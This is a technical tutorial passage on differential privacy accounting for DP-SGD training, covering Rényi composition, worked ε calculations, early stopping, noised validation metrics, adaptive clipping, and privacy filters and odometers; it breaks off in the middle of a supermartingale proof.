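# Privacy filters and odometers for differentially private training whose length and noise are chosen during the run

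## What a fixed-budget privacy guarantee assumes

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person in the data. It applies to published statistics and to machine learning, where a trained model might reveal something about its training records. To meet the standard, a developer adds random noise during training and then reports two numbers, ε and δ, that bound the leak. Software called a privacy accountant computes them from the settings of the run: the number of steps, the amount of noise, and the share of the data used in each step.

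Developers usually fix the run's length and noise level before training begins, and the proof of the (ε, δ) guarantee assumes this. But they sometimes stop when the loss flattens, or lower the noise near the end because the model has stalled. Privacy filters and privacy odometers are accounting rules that keep the guarantee valid when developers make these choices during the run.

### The definition

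Take a randomised algorithm M and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one person's record is present in one and absent from the other. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, explains the bound from the perspective of someone deciding whether to contribute a record. Ignoring δ, contributing can multiply the probability of any outcome they fear by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1.

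The δ term allows rare events that break the e^ε bound. It has to be very small, because an algorithm that published each record outright with probability δ would still meet the definition. The standard advice, which Mironov repeats, is therefore to keep δ far below 1/N when N people contribute.

The guarantee also depends on which pairs of datasets count as neighbours. Most software uses the add/remove definition, which compares a dataset with the same dataset minus one record and so protects whether a record is in the data. If an attacker already knows that a record is in the data and wants to learn its label, the right comparison swaps one record for another. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, point out that an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies only (2ε, (1+e^ε)δ) for a swap. They built swap-based attacks and measured more leakage than the add/remove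 figures would allow. Add/remove remains the convention in accounting for private training, and it protects one training example, so the stated guarantee applies to a person when that person contributed only one example.

### DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step, ordinary gradient descent computes which direction to move the model's parameters to reduce its error on a batch of examples, then moves them slightly that way. In the version from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), each step runs as follows.

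1. Put each of the N training examples into the batch independently with probability q. This is Poisson subsampling, and q is the sampling rate. The batch size varies from step to step around an average of qN.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch. If its length exceeds a chosen clipping norm C, shrink it to length C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
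4. Divide by qN and move the parameters a little way against the result.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing an example changes the sum of gradients by at most C. The noise is scaled to σ times this maximum, for any C. Without clipping, a gradient could be arbitrarily large, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

Abadi and colleagues add noise to the gradient at every training step. Adding it once, to the finished model, would be simpler, but nobody has a tight description of how the final parameters depend on a single example, and noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless. Because the noise is added at each step, the guarantee covers the whole transcript, meaning every noisy gradient and anything else the run releases or acts on. An outsider who sees only the final parameters has less information than the proof assumes.

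One assumption, independent sampling, may not hold in practice. Abadi and colleagues made this assumption for convenience in their analysis, but noted that efficient implementations shuffle the data and split it into batches.

### The privacy loss and why it adds up

Suppose an observer holds an output y and wants to know whether it came from D or from D′. The best evidence is the privacy loss,

$$L(y) = \ln \frac{\Pr[M(D)=y]}{\Pr[M(D')=y]},$$

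with densities in place of probabilities when the output is continuous. A large positive loss means that y strongly favours D, and a loss of zero means that y tells the observer nothing. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no test between the two datasets can beat a threshold on this one number. Since y is random, the loss is random too, and Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, builds the whole theory of composition on its distribution.

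In the worst case for a single DP-SGD step with no subsampling, the extra person shifts the sum by exactly C, and the privacy loss L is normal with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². At σ = 1, the mean is one half and the standard deviation is one. The loss has no upper limit, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0, but large values are rare. The step is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair, the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The exact condition is slightly looser. It requires the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) to be at most δ, which gives little weight to losses just above ε.

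Now let the run take T steps with outputs y₁, …, y_T. Under either dataset, the probability of the whole transcript is the product of each step's probability given everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$L(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\Pr[\,y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\,D\,]}{\Pr[\,y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\,D'\,]} .$$

The identity holds whether the developer fixes all the steps in advance or chooses each one during the run. Bounding the sum is harder, and composition theorems differ in how they do it.

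### Adding ε, and adding Rényi costs

The simplest bound assumes the worst-case privacy loss at every step. If step t is ε_t-differentially private with δ = 0, its loss is at most ε_t, and the total loss is at most the sum of the ε_t. When the steps have nonzero δ terms, those add as well.

Steinke shows that this cannot be improved for δ = 0, and also why it is so pessimistic. In his example an algorithm releases k noisy answers, and the worst total needs all k noise draws to be positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k). Positive and negative losses mostly cancel. Once a small δ is available to cover the freak cases, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The advanced composition theorem gives a total of

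$$\varepsilon = \tfrac12\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2}.$$

For 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives 10. The formula gives about 1.57 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Even this is loose for DP-SGD, because it knows nothing about the steps except their ε. Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov introduced, keeps more. For a number α > 1, called the order, the Rényi divergence between two output distributions P and Q is

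$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

and an algorithm has RDP cost r at order α if this divergence is at most r for every neighbouring pair, in both directions. In effect it is a bound on an exponential moment of the privacy loss. High orders give heavy weight to rare, large losses and low orders care more about typical ones.

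At any given order α, the Rényi divergence bounds of successive steps add. Mironov proves this for two steps with bounds r₁ and r₂ by expressing the pair's divergence through a double integral, with the first output x outside and the second output y inside. For each x, the guarantee on the second step bounds the inner integral by e^((α−1)r₂). This factor comes out of the outer integral because r₂ is the same for every x, a condition that matters a good deal for adaptive runs. The remaining integral is the first step's own, which is at most e^((α−1)r₁).

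One Gaussian step without subsampling costs α/(2σ²). Subsampling makes it much cheaper, since most of the time the person in question is not in the batch and the observer cannot tell. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, reduced the worst case of such a step to a problem on the number line: how far the normal distribution N(0, σ²) lies from a mixture that is N(0, σ²) with probability 1−q and N(1, σ²) with probability q. They also proved that one of the two directions of comparison always gives the larger divergence, so an accountant need only compute that one. For whole-number orders the answer is a finite sum:

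$$r(\alpha)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^{k}\exp\!\left(\frac{k^2-k}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The sum comes from the binomial theorem. The density of the mixture, divided by that of N(0, σ²), equals 1−q plus q times the density ratio of the two normals, and the average of the k-th power of that ratio is the exponential at the end. Setting q = 1 leaves only the term k = α and gives the value without sampling, α/(2σ²), which is useful for checking an implementation. For fractional orders, the same paper gives a convergent series.

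To get back to the pair that people report, Mironov proved that a total RDP cost of r at order α implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon = r + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

The developer may try many orders and keep the smallest ε. In a run with fixed settings, this does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the privacy loss at each order depends only on q, σ and the number of steps, all of which are known before the first gradient is computed.

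### One run in numbers

Consider 1,000 steps of DP-SGD at q = 0.01 and σ = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The formulas give:

| Order α | RDP cost per step | Cost of 1,000 steps | ln(1/δ)/(α−1) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.000583 | 0.583 | 2.303 | 2.89 |
| 7 | 0.000714 | 0.714 | 1.919 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 0.000894 | 0.894 | 1.645 | 2.54 |
| 9 | 0.001782 | 1.782 | 1.439 | 3.22 |

Order 8 is the best whole-number choice, so the certificate is (2.54, 10⁻⁵). Higher orders shrink the conversion term, but the last term of the sum, q^α exp((α²−α)/(2σ²)), eventually grows rapidly. It increases about thirtyfold between orders 8 and 9, from 0.00014 to 0.0043. Without subsampling, the Rényi divergence bound for one step at order 8 would be 4, roughly 4,500 times as large.

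An ε of 2.54 allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 12.7. For a swapped record, the generic conversion gives a guarantee of roughly (ε, δ) = (5.08, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴).

Part of the 2.54 is slack in the bookkeeping. A sharper conversion appears in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026), a development of the theory inside a proof assistant:

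$$\varepsilon = r + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)-\ln\alpha}{\alpha-1}+\ln\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}.$$

At order 8, it lowers the ε for the same run to about 2.11. The noise and the model have not changed, so an ε quoted without its accounting method is hard to compare with another.

The choice of method can matter far more than that. Abadi and colleagues tracked moments of the privacy loss, an approach that RDP later restated. For 10,000 steps at q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gave ε of about 1.26, while the best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34.

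### Exact accounting

Rényi accounting summarises the privacy loss by one number per order. An exact accountant keeps the full privacy loss distribution (PLD). When the steps are independent, the total loss is a sum of independent random variables, so the PLD of the whole run is the convolution of the PLDs of its steps, as Steinke proves. This convolution can be computed quickly with the fast Fourier transform, and the resulting δ at each ε is exact up to numerical error. According to Pradhan and colleagues, both industry and academia have adopted such accountants.

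For a single unsampled step at σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Steinke's exact formula for Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 4.38. Rényi accounting gives 5.30 with Mironov's conversion and about 4.75 with the sharper one.

The same information can be expressed as a trade-off function, which describes how well an attacker can test whether one person's data went into the run. For each rate of false alarms the attacker will tolerate, the function gives the lowest possible rate of misses, so a higher curve means better privacy. f-differential privacy, or f-DP, requires the true curve to lie on or above a chosen curve f. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) recall in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* that an (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case in which f consists of straight segments. They also describe the composition rule, under which the curve for two steps is the curve for testing both outputs jointly.

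Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) uses an especially convenient family of curves. An algorithm satisfies μ-GDP if telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling a draw from N(0, 1) from a draw from N(μ, 1). An unsampled step has μ = 1/σ, and steps with parameters μ₁, …, μ_T together satisfy GDP with parameter √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²). This agrees with the Rényi figures, since *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that μ-GDP implies an RDP bound of αμ²/2 at every order α.

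Exact accounting for DP-SGD needs the whole curve rather than this single number because of subsampling. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, note that the smallest valid μ for a Poisson-subsampled Gaussian step is still 1/σ, however small q is, because the rare case in which the person is in the batch alone determines μ. For the run of 1,000 steps, μ would be about 31.6, which amounts to no protection.

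### Two kinds of adaptivity

DP-SGD is adaptive because the gradient at step 500 depends on the current parameters, which depend on the 499 noisy gradients before it. But whatever the parameters are, step 500 samples at rate q, clips to C and adds noise of size σC, so its worst-case privacy loss is still the value used in the accounting.

From early on, ordinary composition theorems have allowed the choice of the next algorithm to depend on the past, but the number of algorithms and the privacy parameters of each must be fixed beforehand. Regehr and colleagues call this partial adaptivity. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) drew attention to the requirement to fix these in advance, which they described as generally overlooked.

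The noise level can vary during training as long as the schedule is fixed in advance. For example, a developer could specify a noise multiplier of 1 for the first 900 steps and 0.8 for the last 100. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the best whole-number Rényi order is then 6, and Mironov's conversion gives an ε of about 3.38, compared with 2.54 if the multiplier stays at 1 throughout. The lower noise weakens the guarantee but does not invalidate it.

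Now suppose that the developer cuts the noise only if a noisy estimate of the validation loss has stalled by step 900. Some transcripts then lead to a continuation that uses more of the privacy budget than others. The total budget used becomes a random quantity that depends on the outputs, and hence on the data. This is called full adaptivity. Mironov's proof fails here at the line where r₂ comes out of the integral, because that line requires the second step to use the same amount of budget for every first output, and here there are two possible amounts. The developer could count every run as using the larger amount, which is safe but overstates the budget used by runs that never needed the extra accuracy. If the possible settings put no upper limit on the budget used, there is no largest amount to count.

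Rogers and colleagues also treat early stopping as a choice of privacy parameters, because halting amounts to setting the parameter to zero for all later rounds. Their example is a program that keeps answering queries with noise until one noisy answer crosses a threshold. Each answer is private, but the program as a whole satisfies no useful (ε, δ) fixed in advance because it may run for any length of time.

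Training usually has a maximum number of steps, and the guarantee computed for that maximum still holds if the run stops early. Suppose the plan was 1,000 steps at fixed q and σ, which gives a guarantee of (2.54, 10⁻⁵), and the developer stops after 600 because the noisy validation loss has flattened. The guarantee still holds because the stopped run's transcript could be computed from the full run's transcript by discarding the end, and processing an output without going back to the data never weakens differential privacy. But the developer would like a smaller ε, since 400 of the steps were never taken. Entering 600 steps into the accountant gives ε of about 2.18. The fixed-budget theorem supports that figure only if the 600 steps were planned in advance, and here the developer decided to stop based on the run's outputs.

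Tran and colleagues observe that fixing the schedule of sampling rates and noise levels in advance often reduces accuracy, and that adjusting them to the model's behaviour requires privacy accounting that allows for full adaptivity. Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for this accounting. A privacy filter takes a budget chosen before the run and halts the run before the privacy loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer needs no budget and gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss that, with high probability, holds at all steps simultaneously.

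With fixed parameters, a single composition theorem answers both questions. Rogers and colleagues proved that the two questions need separate answers under full adaptivity, and that in some regimes an odometer cannot match the bounds a filter achieves. A developer also cannot rely on the most precise accountant available for either task, because Regehr and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both proved in 2026 that using exact composition as a stopping rule can let a run exceed its budget.

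## Which training metrics may steer the run

Privacy filters and odometers both assume that the developer bases decisions only on the transcript. If a decision depends on the data in any other way, the accounting does not include that dependence, and the final ε is wrong.

The most useful metric to watch is usually the error on held-out private data. In simulations at ε = 0.8, *How Private is Your Attention?* (2025) found that test error fell for about 140 iterations of private training and then rose as the injected noise accumulated. To stop near such a turning point, a developer needs some signal of where it is.

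### Free, payable and forbidden signals

| Signal | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradients, current weights, ε used so far | Free | They come from outputs that the accounting already covers |
| Loss or accuracy on public data | Free | Private records affect it only through the weights |
| Loss, accuracy or gradient norms on private data, with noise added | Payable | Each is a new query on the data with its own privacy cost |
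| The same quantities without noise | Forbidden | One person can change a decision with certainty |

Some signals add no privacy loss because of post-processing, the rule that differentially private outputs can be analysed without further loss as long as the analysis doesn't use the training data again. The current weights are the initial weights plus a series of noisy updates, so the developer may analyse them in any way, including scoring them on public data. But if the developer reacts to a signal by lowering the noise, each later step adds more privacy loss, and the accounting has to include that.

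The loss that a training script prints at every step is forbidden as a signal for steering the run, even though the script has already computed it. Storing the loss does no harm if nobody sees it and nothing depends on it. Once a developer looks at the curve and decides to stop, the decision depends on raw data, just as it would if the stopping rule were in the code. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 713 questions that test whether language models can check privacy claims, lists as a typical error a stopping rule, hyperparameter or initialisation that depends on private data without privacy protection.

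### How a raw threshold exposes one person

Suppose a developer checks the exact number of correct answers on a private validation set after every step. The run stops when the count reaches 9,000 or at step 1,000, whichever comes first.

Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including extreme ones. Suppose the validation set contains 8,999 copies of one image with the right label and 1,000 copies with a wrong label, each from a different person, and one more person may have contributed another correctly labelled copy. If that person did, the count of correct predictions reaches 9,000 when the model learns the right label, and the run stops. Otherwise the count never exceeds 8,999 and the run continues to step 1,000. An early stop therefore proves that the person is in the data.

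The privacy loss of such a transcript is infinite, and δ would have to be at least the probability of an early stop, which is close to 1 if the model reliably learns the image. More gradient noise might delay the learning, but the two counts would still differ by one. An accountant that receives only q, σ and the number of steps still returns a small ε.

In real runs, the validation count will seldom be at the exact value where one person changes the outcome. When it is, an attacker who knows everyone else's records and sees the weights can recompute the count and draw the same conclusion.

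Keeping the length of the run secret is not a dependable fix. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari (2026), in *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation*, simulated a client that runs an optimisation on a remote quantum computer, using a protocol that hides everything from the server except the number of rounds. The client stopped when its objective levelled off. Using only the number of rounds, which the server's ordinary job log records, an attacker identified which of ten problems the client was solving in 34% of single sessions, compared with 10% by chance. The attacker was identifying a whole problem, so the figure does not measure how much the length of a run would leak about one record.

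### What a noised metric costs

Adding noise turns a raw metric into a payable one. Let Δ be the sensitivity, the most that one person can change the metric, and let s be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Then k evaluations have a Rényi cost at order α of

$$k\cdot\frac{\alpha\,\Delta^2}{2s^2}.$$

The formula follows from the charge for Gaussian noise that Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to Spend Privacy*, apply to each training step.

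The number of correct answers on a private validation set has sensitivity 1, because each person adds at most one correct answer. If each count gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation 50, the Rényi divergence bound for 20 evaluations is 20·8/(2·2500) = 0.032 at order 8. The bound for the 1,000-step run from the previous section, with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, is 0.894 at that order. If the same people supplied the training and validation data, the total would be 0.926, and ε would rise from 2.54 to 2.57.

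On 10,000 validation examples, a standard deviation of 50 is half a percentage point of accuracy. With that much noise, the developer can see a model stall or collapse, but not improve by a tenth of a point. Privacy loss grows with the inverse square of the noise, so at a standard deviation of 10, the same 20 evaluations would add 0.8, nearly as much as the training. To turn the count into an accuracy, the developer should divide by a fixed public number, because the size of the validation set is itself private under the add/remove definition.

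The developer has to cap each example's cross-entropy loss before summing, because the loss has no upper limit. It is about 13.8, for example, when the model gives the true label a probability of one in a million. With a cap of 5, the sum has sensitivity 5, so adding noise of standard deviation 250 to it uses as much of the privacy budget as adding noise of standard deviation 50 to the count. On 10,000 examples, the noise in the average loss then has standard deviation 0.025.

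One DPrivBench question describes a version of private gradient descent that also tests the sum of the losses against a threshold and stops when the sum crosses it. The test adds noise scaled to the gradient clipping norm. But clipping limits the length of each example's gradient, not its loss, so one person can change the sum by far more than the noise can hide. The algorithm therefore does not meet its stated privacy guarantee. GPT-5, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, answered correctly and identified the stopping test as the cause, finding that the gradient steps alone would have stayed within the privacy budget. Capping each loss, adding fresh noise scaled to the cap, and including the test in the privacy accounting would fix the algorithm.

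### Separate people for training and validation

If each person's data is in only one of the training and validation sets, the privacy losses from the two sets need not be added, because each person loses privacy only through queries on their own set. Removing someone from the training set changes the gradients, but it affects the validation counts only through the weights. Removing someone from the validation set changes the counts, but it affects later gradients only through the developer's reaction to the noisy counts. Both indirect effects are post-processing, which adds no privacy loss.

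In the example, ε remains 2.54 for people in the training set. For people in the validation set, only the 20 noisy counts add to the privacy loss, which gives an ε of about 0.43 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with the best Rényi order, near 55. A single guarantee for everyone uses the larger ε, so the validation metric does not increase it. If the settings change during the run, the developer tracks privacy loss separately for each group.

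The split must not depend on the data. A safe method is to assign each person by an independent coin flip, so that adding one person does not move anyone else. Every pair of sets must also be disjoint. Another DPrivBench question splits the data into a sequence of sets but requires only consecutive sets to be disjoint. One person could then be in sets 1 and 3 and incur privacy loss twice. Of the models tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the problem, in one of five attempts.

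Held-out people's records don't help train the model. On a small dataset, leaving them out may hurt accuracy more than adding 0.032 to the privacy loss would.

### Private threshold tests

A developer who only wants to know when to stop does not need the count itself. The AboveThreshold algorithm, the core of the sparse vector technique, reveals only whether the count has reached a threshold. It works as follows for a count with sensitivity 1 and a privacy parameter ε′.

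1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε′ to the threshold once, and keep the result secret. Laplace noise falls off exponentially on both sides of zero.
2. At each check, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε′ to the exact count.
3. Stop the first time the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, and reveal nothing else.

The whole sequence is (ε′, 0)-differentially private, however many checks come before the stop, because one secret threshold protects all the "not yet" answers. If a person's record raises every count by one, a threshold one higher would give the same answers, and the threshold noise makes those two thresholds similarly likely. Only the final "stop" needs the noise on the count for protection. Another test after that needs new threshold noise and uses more of the privacy budget.

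At ε′ = 0.1, the threshold test's Rényi privacy loss at order 8 is at most 8·0.1²/2 = 0.04, close to that of the 20 noisy counts. The noise on each check is also similar, with a standard deviation of about 57. The threshold test has an advantage when checks are frequent, because 200 noisy counts would bring the privacy loss to 0.32, while the bound for the threshold test would still be 0.04.

AboveThreshold may stop the run too soon, because each check is another chance for a large noise draw. Suppose that the true count stays 100 below the threshold (one percentage point of accuracy) for 20 checks. At ε′ = 0.1, AboveThreshold stops the run within those 20 checks with a probability of about 57%. If the developer released noisy counts with a standard deviation of 50 instead, at least one would cross the threshold with a probability of about 37%, but the developer could average several of them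 before acting, without further privacy loss. AboveThreshold reports only whether the threshold was crossed, so it gives the developer no counts to average. Raising the threshold makes a premature stop less likely but a late one more likely.

With AboveThreshold at ε′ = 16, 92% of Mohamed and Al-Kuwari's quantum optimisation runs stopped before their natural end, and the average loss in solution quality was 76% of the error that remained in an ordinary run. With a fixed number of rounds, set at the median run length, the loss was only 10%. These figures do not apply to training runs, because Mohamed and Al-Kuwari were hiding the entire problem, which made the sensitivity the full range of the stopping statistic. In training, one person changes a count of 10,000 by one, so the noise can be far smaller relative to the signal. Their preference for a fixed length is still worth considering if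 public data or earlier projects suggest a good one.

### Stopping on gradients that are already noisy

Some runs can decide when to stop by using noisy values whose privacy loss they have already counted. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) did this for boosted decision trees, a model that adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The system builds on S-BDT, a private learner that chooses each tree's splits at random, then computes each leaf's value from noisy sums over the training examples in that leaf, including a sum of their gradients.

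When the model predicts a number, such as an insurance cost, the gradients measure how far off its predictions are and in which direction. Early in training, their sum tends to keep the same sign because the predictions are consistently too high or too low. When that bias is gone, the sum is near zero and may change sign. To detect a clear reversal, the stopping rule adds up the noisy sums with the new sign and stops training once the total exceeds a cutoff, which is a multiple of the standard deviation of the noise. The cutoff also rises with the ε used so far, so that runs with less noise continue for longer. The run already has the noisy sums and the ε used so far, so the rule needs no extra query.

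The right number of trees in the tests ranged from 60 on an abalone dataset to 6,000 on census data. With all other settings fixed in advance, early stopping clearly beat a fixed number of trees on both datasets with numerical targets. For classification it helped only at low ε, which is unsurprising because the derivation assumes squared error. Early stopping still did worse than S-BDT with settings tuned on the private data without privacy protection.

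The comparison needs a caveat because Kirschte and colleagues report, for each early-stopped run, only the privacy loss from the trees it trained. They acknowledge that this is not a guarantee set in advance. Under a privacy filter, other analyses of the same data can use whatever privacy budget the run leaves.

### Adaptive clipping

Developers also like to adjust the clipping norm C. Clipping distorts the gradients if C is too small, and the noise, which has standard deviation σC, obscures them if C is too large. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) states that changing C during the run adds no privacy loss, provided that the noise scales with the new C and the choice of C depends only on the transcript.

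Given the transcript so far, C is a fixed number, and the privacy loss of a step with clipping norm C and noise σC depends only on q and σ. This loss is the same after every transcript, so ordinary fixed-budget accounting is enough and the run does not need a filter. The learning rate can also be chosen freely, because it is applied only after the noise is added.

If the developer changes the clipping norm C but keeps the standard deviation of the noise fixed, the noise multiplier σ changes. With a standard deviation of 1, raising C from 1 to 1.5 lowers σ from 1 to 0.67, which increases the step's privacy loss.

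Their own method computes C from the weights. Every 10 to 100 steps, it fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues of one weight matrix and moves C up or down to bring the fitted exponent towards 4. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for a fixed C at the same privacy level. On a version of CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven classes, it led four other adaptive clipping methods by less than half a percentage point, about the size of the variation between runs. Its main advantage is that adjusting C this way uses no extra privacy budget.

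The argument does not cover one detail of their update, which divides the noisy sum by the actual number of examples in the batch, an exact count that one person can change. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) points out that the original DP-SGD divides by the expected batch size qN, while some newer versions divide by the actual size. Of the two, only dividing by a fixed qN is post-processing, so the standard analysis of the noisy sum does not cover dividing by the actual size.

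Many developers would rather set C from the gradient norms themselves, for example at their median. Raw norms are forbidden, but there is a cheap payable version. At each step, count the examples in the batch whose gradients are shorter than the current C, add noise, and raise C if the count is too low or reduce it if the count is too high. The count has sensitivity 1. Releasing it with noise of standard deviation s, together with the noisy gradient sum, costs the same as one step with a noise multiplier σ′ given by

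$$\frac{1}{\sigma'^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{s^2}.$$

With σ = 1 and s = 10, σ′ is about 0.995, which raises ε from 2.54 to 2.57 over the 1,000-step run at q = 0.01. If the average batch has 500 examples, noise of 10 is two percentage points, which is small enough to track a median.

### Schedules chosen on the sensitive data

A developer may also choose the whole noise schedule before the run starts. If the choice uses only public data, synthetic data or earlier experience, it costs nothing. If it uses the sensitive data, the choice is itself a query. Biccari and Song proved a bound for this case. Suppose that a private procedure with cost ρ_sel selects the schedule, and that no schedule it can return costs more than ρ_max. The selection and the training together then cost at most

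$$\rho_{\text{sel}}+\rho_{\text{max}},$$

where multiplying ρ by α gives the Rényi cost at order α. The training must use fresh noise, and the initial weights must not depend on the sensitive data except through what the selection has already paid for.

The bound follows from Mironov's proof of composition, with the largest possible Rényi divergence of training in place of the second step's divergence. The same reasoning works for subsampled steps at a single Rényi order. For example, a developer might run 100 private steps at q = 0.01 and σ = 1 as a pilot, then use the noisy gradients to choose among schedules that each have a Rényi divergence of at most 0.894 at order 8. The pilot adds 0.089, which raises ε from 2.54 to 2.63.

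Even when the pilot runs are private, a developer who compares them by raw validation loss is using a forbidden signal. The comparison can be made private, but according to Kirschte and colleagues, trying many settings and privately keeping the best usually takes two to three times the ε of a single run.

The bound also assumes the privacy loss of the schedule with the highest loss on the list, even when the selection returns one with a lower loss. To use the difference for more training steps, the developer needs a privacy filter, which counts the privacy loss of each step during the run.

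## Keeping an adaptive run within a budget set in advance

An adaptive run does not need a privacy filter if only its stopping time depends on the transcript, because the fixed-budget guarantee for the planned maximum length already covers the run.

That guarantee can also cover some changes of settings. Suppose the developer treats the plan as a set of limits: at most 1,000 steps, σ never below 1 and q never above 0.01. Within those limits, every choice may depend on the transcript. A step at σ = 1.5 reveals no more than a step at σ = 1 with extra noise added afterwards, and a lower sampling rate only makes a given person less likely to be in the batch. Regehr and colleagues give the general rule that if every step is at least as private as the planned step, whatever came before it, the whole run is at least as private as the planned run. The rule compares full privacy loss distributions,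 so the developer can compute the plan's guarantee with an exact accountant.

But the developer cannot use the unused privacy budget. After 600 steps at σ = 2, the run has used far less privacy than the plan allowed but must still end at step 1,000. *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, 2021) gives an example in which the plan was to fine-tune an image model for 50 epochs (passes over the data) at ε = 5.76. A developer who prefers the model from epoch 20 still has to report ε = 5.76. The developer needs a filter to turn unused privacy into extra steps or to go below the planned noise.

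### The rule and how to run it

A Rényi filter has two fixed parameters, an order α and a budget B. Its inputs are the RDP costs r₁, …, r_t at order α of the steps taken so far and of the step the developer wants to take next:

$$F_{\alpha,B}(r_1,\dots,r_t)=\begin{cases}\text{continue} & \text{if } r_1+\dots+r_t\le B,\\ \text{halt} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A filter is valid if the distributions of the transcript up to the halt have Rényi divergence at most B at order α, in both directions, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every strategy for choosing the next step from the transcript. Since the definition covers every strategy, the developer can make decisions by hand without writing down a policy beforehand.

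1. Before the run, fix α, δ and the target ε, and set B = ε − ln(1/δ)/(α−1).
2. Before each step, choose q and σ from the transcript and compute the step's RDP cost at order α.
3. If that cost would take the total above B, do not run the step. Propose a cheaper one or end the run.
4. Otherwise run the step and add its cost to the total.
5. Treat each noised metric as a step of its own, and check its cost before computing it.
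6. At the end, report the (ε, δ) fixed at the start.

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, point out that after a filter halts a run, the developer can revise the refused step, for instance by adding more noise, and submit it again.

The developer has to check that each step fits within the budget B before running it. If training stops only after the accountant's total passes B, the last step has already exceeded the budget. Lécuyer noted in 2021 that libraries for private deep learning recorded each computation as it happened and left it to users to avoid early stopping and parameter changes. A developer using such a library can see the running total but needs extra code to enforce the budget.

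The privacy loss counted in step 2 also has to be the worst case for the chosen settings, not the loss from the actual output. The actual loss is often much smaller, but *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows that a simple filter based on it can fail. Suppose a rule allows the next step as long as the chance of it pushing the actual loss above ε is at most δ, and each step publishes the data outright with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. Until the data is published, the actual loss is zero and the next step passes the check, so the run continues until the data is public. The paper also constructs a valid filter based on actual losses, but that filter has to look one step ahead and set aside part of δ for every round it may run.

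### Why the running total is a valid bound

The standard composition proof for RDP assumes that each step's privacy cost is fixed in advance, which is not true of an adaptive run. Feldman and Zrnic's proof does not need this assumption because it tracks a quantity from which each step's cost is subtracted as the run proceeds.

Let L_t be the privacy loss after t steps, R_t = r₁ + … + r_t the total cost, and

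$$M_t=\exp\big((\alpha-1)(L_t-R_t)\big),\qquad M_0=1,$$

with the outputs drawn from the run on D. Given the first t−1 outputs, the settings of step t are known, so r_t is just a number. By the definition of Rényi divergence, the average of exp((α−1)·loss) over the output of step t is at most exp((α−1)r_t). Subtracting r_t in the exponent cancels this growth, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}]\le M_{t-1}.$$

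A process with this property is a supermartingale. For example, a gambler's fortune is a supermartingale when no available bet has a positive expected gain. By the optional stopping theorem, such a gambler can't make a profit on average by choosing when to leave, provided that the decision uses only past results and the number of rounds has some upper limit.

The filter's halting time T meets both conditions. The cost of step t+1 follows from the first t outputs, so the decision to halt before it does too, and the developer can set the upper limit as high as they like because it does not appear in the bound. Hence E[M_T] ≤ 1. The filter also guarantees R_T ≤ B on every transcript, so M_T is at least exp((α−1)(L_T − B)). Putting the two together,

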